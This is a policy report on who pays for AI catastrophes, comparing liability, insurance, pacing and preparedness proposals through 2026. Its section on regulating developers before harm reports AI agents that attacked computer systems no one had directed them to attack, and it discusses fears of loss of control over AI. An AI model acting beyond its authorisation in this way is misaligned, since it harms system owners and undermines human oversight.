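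In this example, the charge becomes impossible to pay even when the chance of extinction is small. A one-in-a-million chance would cost $80 billion, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, and a 1-in-1,000 chance would cost $80 trillion. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026). But insurers would reach the capacity limit long before $80 billion, so a developer would again be judgment-proof for much of the charge.

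The courts would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests using safety tests to judge whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The estimates would have to reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. Trout expects such estimates to vary widely from court to court and doubts that they would give developers clear guidance on what to fix. Some developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Trout adds that punitive damages for harm that never happened would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process.

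In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that liability does not work well for dangers that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to reduce the large danger. This is why the formula gives so much weight to the connection between the small accidents and the large danger.

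Both proposals depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk that nobody can check. Trout's fee has the advantage of applying to every large training run, including one that produces a dangerous system with no history of accidents. Under Weil's rule, the developer of that system would pay nothing until the system injured someone.

### Whether insurance would make developers safer

In December 2025, Trout examined when insurers improve safety enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers have the most room to improve safety where companies have little incentive to be careful. Frontier AI developers are racing one another, are often overconfident, and underinvest in safety research because competitors benefit from it too. Whether insurers do improve safety depends on the risk, the customer, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete.

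Trout concluded that an ordinary insurance requirement would probably not achieve much. Trout instead recommended a requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a few large developers to form a mutual or use one specialist insurer. A developer could not meet it with a captive (an insurer it owns), which would have little independence. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the recommendation would not obviously favour ordinary commercial insurers.

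Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical because of what happened in cyber insurance. Companies were not required to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums, but they still had little evidence about which precautions worked best.

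Some insurers also helped customers avoid liability rather than prevent attacks. They supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, because victims might use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI. They think California was wise to focus its 2025 AI law on making developers report risks and incidents, so that regulators and insurers would have better data.

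There is some evidence on the other side. The Tech Policy Press article *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* says insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, a standard precaution.

Trout (2026) replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and AI insurers could similarly test a live model by attacking it. Trout argues that even crude premiums would discourage reckless growth, because a company that uses more AI would pay more. But if a developer's premium depended on revenue, making the same amount of AI safer would not lower it.

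Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years or one every 200 years. The insurers' estimate proved much closer. Serious safety incidents later fell by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit, though a public regulator also inspected the same plants.

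Both sides want mandatory reporting, and Trout says that even sceptics accept that specialised mutuals can work. It is less clear whether a mutual would work among competing AI companies. The nuclear mutual developed among electric utilities that mostly served separate regions, so an owner could share a safety problem without losing customers to a neighbour. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and may not want rivals to inspect their models. They would also control the mutual together, and all of them would prefer lower premiums. Trout suggests that if they refused to form one, the government could make insurance compulsory and require insurers to provide it jointly.

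Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance probably would not work without liability, because a developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little reason to buy cover.

### Bills on developers' liability

American legislators proposed both more and less liability in 2026. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harmed them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A week earlier, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. An earlier Senate draft would have given AI companies a duty of care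 while overriding state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have gone furthest in limiting liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and Cutinello described it as an initiative of OpenAI. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet these conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

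An Illinois bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It covered harm from biological and nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone make. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*, quotes a Wired report that OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that would make developers liable.

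Under the threshold, a developer could have owed the full amount for carelessly causing $900 million of property damage, but nothing for carelessly causing $1.1 billion. The nuclear cap has no such gap, because operators remain liable even for large accidents.

| | Nuclear law for large reactors | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for a careless catastrophe | Up to about $16.3 billion, shared by the industry | None |
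| Proof of fault | Not needed after a serious accident | Victims must show intent or recklessness |
| Insurance | $500 million per site | None required |
| Money from other companies | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge | None |
| Losses above the limit | Congress must consider a compensation plan | No provision |
| Main condition of protection | A federal licence and proof of ability to pay | Published safety documents, or EU or federal terms |

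If a careless nuclear accident caused $5 billion of damage, victims could recover the full amount from insurers and reactor owners, but under Illinois's SB 3444, victims of a similar AI accident could have recovered nothing from the developer. When the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear cap in 1978, it gave weight to the fund that the law guaranteed to victims, which the Illinois bill did not match. Weil told Munis that near-total protection in return for such weak requirements was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused harm intentionally.

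The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have removed the liability, and with it the need for insurance, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the loss. It did not pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July. It requires frontier developers to publish how they manage safety risks (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must also pay for annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but the law gives victims no new right to sue (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). SB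 315 requires more of developers than SB 3444 did and does not shield them from ordinary lawsuits, but it provides no money for victims if a developer cannot pay.

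## How AI is governed where insurance is missing

By December 2026, the United States had adopted none of the proposed schemes for paying for an AI catastrophe. Other forms of governance can take their place. Businesses may avoid AI that they cannot insure, so that insurers in effect decide how widely it is used. The state may regulate developers before they cause harm. Governments and companies may prepare for disasters they might fail to prevent. If none of this happens, customers and victims bear the losses.

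### Businesses that avoid what they cannot insure

According to CSIS, many American businesses, and perhaps most, are "effectively prohibited" from activities they cannot insure. In one of its examples, the United States and its European allies in 2012 cut off spill and collision insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without this insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply.

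The lack of insurance worked as a ban because ports demanded proof of cover. Mortgage lenders had a similar effect on American construction after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where nobody demands proof, businesses usually operate without cover. For years before 2020, most American restaurants with business-interruption cover had policies that excluded viruses, and they still operated.

AI falls between these cases. CSIS notes that companies routinely refuse to work with suppliers who lack the right insurance, so a software firm whose liability policy excluded AI might lose hospitals and banks as customers. But nobody checks the insurance of an accountant who uses AI to draft letters. If the accountant saves $50,000 a year and faces a 1% yearly chance of an uninsured $500,000 claim, the expected loss is only $5,000 a year. The accountant will probably keep using AI unless one such claim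 would close the firm.

CSIS's warning concerns future policy renewals, and it presents a near-ban as the worst case. AI use has grown very quickly since 2023, but CSIS says most existing policies still cover AI, so this growth shows little about what businesses would do without cover.

Inadequate insurance has not stopped the companies most able to cause a catastrophe from operating. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident, and it continued to train and sell models. Exclusions from ordinary business policies would mainly restrain Anthropic's customers, few of whom could cause a disaster on that scale.

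CSIS also acknowledges the objection that insurers set safety standards without being accountable to voters. It replies that legislators are often too slow, and insurers shaped corporate cybersecurity while Congress debated it for decades. This reply holds for insurers that attach conditions to their cover, but not for those that simply exclude AI.

### Control before harm

U.S. states have begun to regulate frontier developers directly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report incidents. Disclosure helps officials learn of dangers, but it does not by itself stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.

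In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies called for stronger measures in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them eventually signed. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted governments to have the option of slowing down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

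Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask for one in September, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

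Later that month the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by early December. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expected more action once Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January.

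#### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes the law's main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, provided it followed a defined procedure.

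Amodei also proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities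 by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, and thinks making AI safe will require many years of slower development.

Amodei wants AI regulation to add to existing liability law rather than replace it. He says that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new law should not protect them from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). By contrast, the failed Illinois bill SB 3444 would have removed most of a developer's liability for a catastrophe if it published safety documents. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development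 (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggested that Amodei's position on liability might matter most to insurers. The claims they pay depend on what their customers owe. Under Amodei's proposal, however, victims would still have to prove fault, and a developer that owed more than it had would still be judgment-proof.

Other proposals would also let the state stop a model. Stan reported that Senate negotiators had drafted such a power in September. Anthropic told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). Politico obtained a confidential draft bill of Anthropic's that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked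 only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

#### How far this is precaution in Ewald's sense

Such laws and proposals resemble the precaution Ewald described in 1997, though not in every respect. The comparison in the table is this report's own.

| Ewald's description | AI laws and proposals in 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The harm may be serious and irreversible | Amodei fears loss of control and biological weapons, but Anthropic's draft bill also covers $1 billion of damage | Partly |
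| People act before science has established the danger | Officials could block a model before it had harmed anyone | Closely |
| A maker must suspect an apparently innocent enterprise | Developers would assess the risks of every new frontier model | Closely |
| Science raises doubts that it may not settle | Amodei expects research during a slowdown to reduce the risk greatly | Poorly |
| The decision is political | Officials would decide which risks were unacceptable | Closely |
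| Failing to act on a doubt can be a fault | Developers would owe damages for a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the regulations | Partly |

The proposals are much milder than Ewald's image of a demon hidden in every enterprise. Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He changed his mind after an actual incident. His reasoning is closer to that of the French court that found officials at fault in the contaminated-blood case for failing to act once practical evidence had accumulated. A waiting period that an agency can adjust also resembles the provisional, proportionate measures in the French Environmental Charter.

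The burden of proof differs between developers' proposals. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would have to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk. VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose requiring developers to prove their safeguards work before making AI more capable than an agreed limit. This is more precautionary, because doubt about the safeguards would be enough to stop development at that limit.

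The $1 billion loss threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is also far below the compensation limit, at a twentieth of the cover that Trout thinks one company could buy. The bill would therefore apply precaution to some harms that insurance could pay for, as well as to those that nobody could repair.

### Objections to precaution

#### Who defines the danger

Precaution gives power to whoever decides what counts as a threat, as Aradau and van Munster observed of the war on terror. The US government used such power over AI before Congress had passed any law on frontier models. In June 2026 it barred foreign access to Anthropic's best models. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (Eastland, Green and Cook, 2026) describes this as a reversal of policy. CSIS says the government used export controls, which Congress had not designed for this purpose.

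Amodei proposes a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise proposes a power to block dangerous models but warns against regulatory power that is too broad. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. He still prefers government control to trusting companies, which profit from their own decisions.

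The June restrictions strengthen the case for a specific law. Since the government can already restrict a model under general powers, a law with clear grounds and a right of appeal could limit officials as well as empower them. The draft bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. One agency would be easier to hold responsible than several, but developers could also focus their lobbying on it.

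#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to protect a company from competitors. Sacks argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs but the makers of many small custom models could not. If assessments, tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take up about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 20% for a company with $100 million in revenue.

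Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most capable models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. Exempting small companies would spare them the cost but would not address that danger.

Amodei's position on liability is some evidence against the charge. He rejects giving companies immunity in return for obeying the rules, which a company that mainly wanted protection would have reason to ask for. Anthropic also opposed SB 3444, which would have protected it. But fault-based liability would cost developers less than the strict liability that Trout and others propose, and Anthropic drafted the threshold at which the government could act against it. The charge is therefore a good reason for legislators to get technical advice from people who do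 not work for developers, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

In September Sacks had offered an alternative, telling developers that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for exemptions from competition law and for an approval process that would override product liability. He believed that liability and market pressure already disciplined developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

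Liability cannot replace control for the largest dangers, because no developer could pay for the damage. Voluntary restraint is also weak because, as the employees said in July, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, raises another concern about cost. Londono wants one federal law to override state laws because he considers a patchwork of rules expensive and confusing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single law would be cheaper to obey, but if Congress made it too weak, Illinois could no longer make up for that with its audits.

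#### The cost of delay

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this delay seriously because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and the waiting period delayed this by four months. The delay would lead to about 3.3 million deaths. With roughly eight billion people alive, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,400. Nobody can show whether a four-month delay would do that. The effect would depend largely on how researchers used the time, and a delay that let a less careful rival take the lead could increase the risk.

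Supporters of a slowdown also dispute how much it would delay progress. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that slower, smoother development ends up faster. This would be true if, for example, it prevented an accident that would have led governments to halt AI development for years.

Leicht (2026) makes a more practical objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, which is that nobody had defined how pacing would work. Unlike a pause, pacing means governments could speed AI up or slow it down as their confidence in its safety changed. Amodei published a specific mechanism twelve days later, a waiting period, but officials would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable than the last one.

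### Preparing for AI disasters

Preparedness avoids some of these disputes, because people can plan for a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is or restricting anyone. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who are associated with Harvard University, propose that the US government ask insurers every year to estimate the losses from hypothetical AI disasters.

Their model is the Treasury's annual data call on terrorism insurance. The Treasury describes an attack in detail, and each insurer calculates how much it would owe and how much the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines an exploding cargo plane over data centres in Virginia with a cyber attack on a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore its service. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 except for small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. In one scenario,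 an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice the $100 billion at which the terrorism programme stops paying.

The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version could show which businesses depend on the same provider and where a failure would spread. Carpenter and colleagues think it would also produce more disciplined estimates than ordinary war games, because insurers regularly estimate losses with their own money at stake.

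They acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, so it might be too large for this kind of exercise. But they argue that an AI-assisted cyber attack or epidemic would cause many of the losses that insurers already estimate for other causes. This argument is less convincing for a loss of control over AI, which insurers have no way to model.

Exclusions would also make insurers' reported losses a poorer measure of total damage. Suppose a disaster caused by AI did $100 billion of damage, of which insurers would normally cover $40 billion. If half of that cover excluded AI, insurers would report losses of only $20 billion. An AI data call would therefore have to include uninsured damage, which insurers have less reason to study.

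Carpenter and colleagues also respond to the worry that such an exercise would spread alarm and hold back innovation. They expect it to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. But the terrorism data call covers what an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so a high figure might alarm people even if the event were unlikely.

Some practical preparation has begun. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the threat from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Cryptographers formed an emergency review group after unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack recent encryption standards, although the attack needed impractical amounts of computing power. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures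 could speed up the response to a disaster, but they don't compensate victims.

### Losses left with customers and victims

If nobody prevents or insures a loss, contracts often determine who bears it. CSIS describes how developers' liability caps pass losses to the businesses that use their models, and then to consumers.

Suppose a software company pays a developer $500,000 a year for a model and sells a medical tool based on it to 200 clinics for $10,000 a year each. An error in the model costs 50 of the clinics $400,000 each, or $20 million in total. If every contract caps liability at one year's payments, each of those clinics can recover $10,000 from the software company, which can recover the full $500,000 it owes them from the developer. The clinics bear the other $19.5 million, and if they cannot pay their injured patients, the patients bear part of it.

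Developers also take on some of other parties' losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed indemnities (promises to cover certain losses for others) with no fixed limit. If these resemble developers' usual promises about intellectual property, they would not help someone injured by a model.

Injured patients, who never signed the contracts, can still sue the developer, and European law will soon make this easier. Constantin explains that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Developers cannot exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim under it, not businesses that have lost money, so the clinics would gain little from it.

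This arrangement can last a long time when losses are small and scattered, because each customer has little reason to campaign for a new law. It is less stable after a disaster. American insurers left most pandemic losses with businesses, and Congress approved trillions of dollars of relief within a year. A government that makes no plan for a large AI loss may have to pay for it anyway, without collecting any premiums or requiring any precautions beforehand.

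### Sequence or mixture

Ewald can be read as describing a sequence in which insurance reaches its limit and precaution then takes over. The table shows how the same forms of government appear in each American case.

| Case | Private insurance | Control before harm | Preparation | Losses left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | $500 million per reactor site | Federal licensing and safety rules | Studies of severe accidents | Losses above the cap, unless Congress acts |
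| Terrorism | Widely available with federal support | Surveillance and pre-emptive war | Annual loss scenarios | Uninsured losses and many from nuclear or biological attacks |
| Pandemic closures | Excluded from most policies | Orders to close businesses | Plans and disease surveillance | Losses that public aid did not cover |
| AI in late 2026 | Cover in most existing policies, with more exclusions | Disclosure laws, export controls and proposals to block models | Early steps and a proposed data call | Losses above the caps in developers' contracts |

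The cases support combining precaution with insurance. Reactor owners have needed both a licence and insurance since 1957. The United States restored terrorism cover in 2002, a few months before it invaded Iraq as a precaution against future attacks. In the pandemic, precautionary closures came before the main insurance disputes because they caused many of the losses that businesses claimed.

State support for insurers also dates back to at least the nineteenth century. Pauly's *The fate of the world may rest on humanity's most boring invention* describes an 1861 fire in the Swiss town of Glarus that destroyed or damaged 793 buildings. The most exposed private insurer owed a quarter of the covered losses and escaped bankruptcy only because government agencies took over much of its debt. Pauly asks whether climate change and AI have brought this partnership between insurers and states to its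 limit.

American politicians are also pursuing several forms of governance at once. On a single day in October 2026, one House Democrat released a draft law to make it easier to sue AI developers after harm occurs, and a leading Senate Democrat announced a framework for preventing catastrophes, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A narrower version of the sequence may still be right, in which precaution replaces insurance only for harms that money cannot repair. The arguments of 2026 partly fit this version, since Amodei's strongest reason for controlling AI early is that people might permanently lose control of it. But his stated reasons for slowing down were the technology's acceleration and an actual incident, not insurers' withdrawal, and most business policies still covered AI when he wrote.
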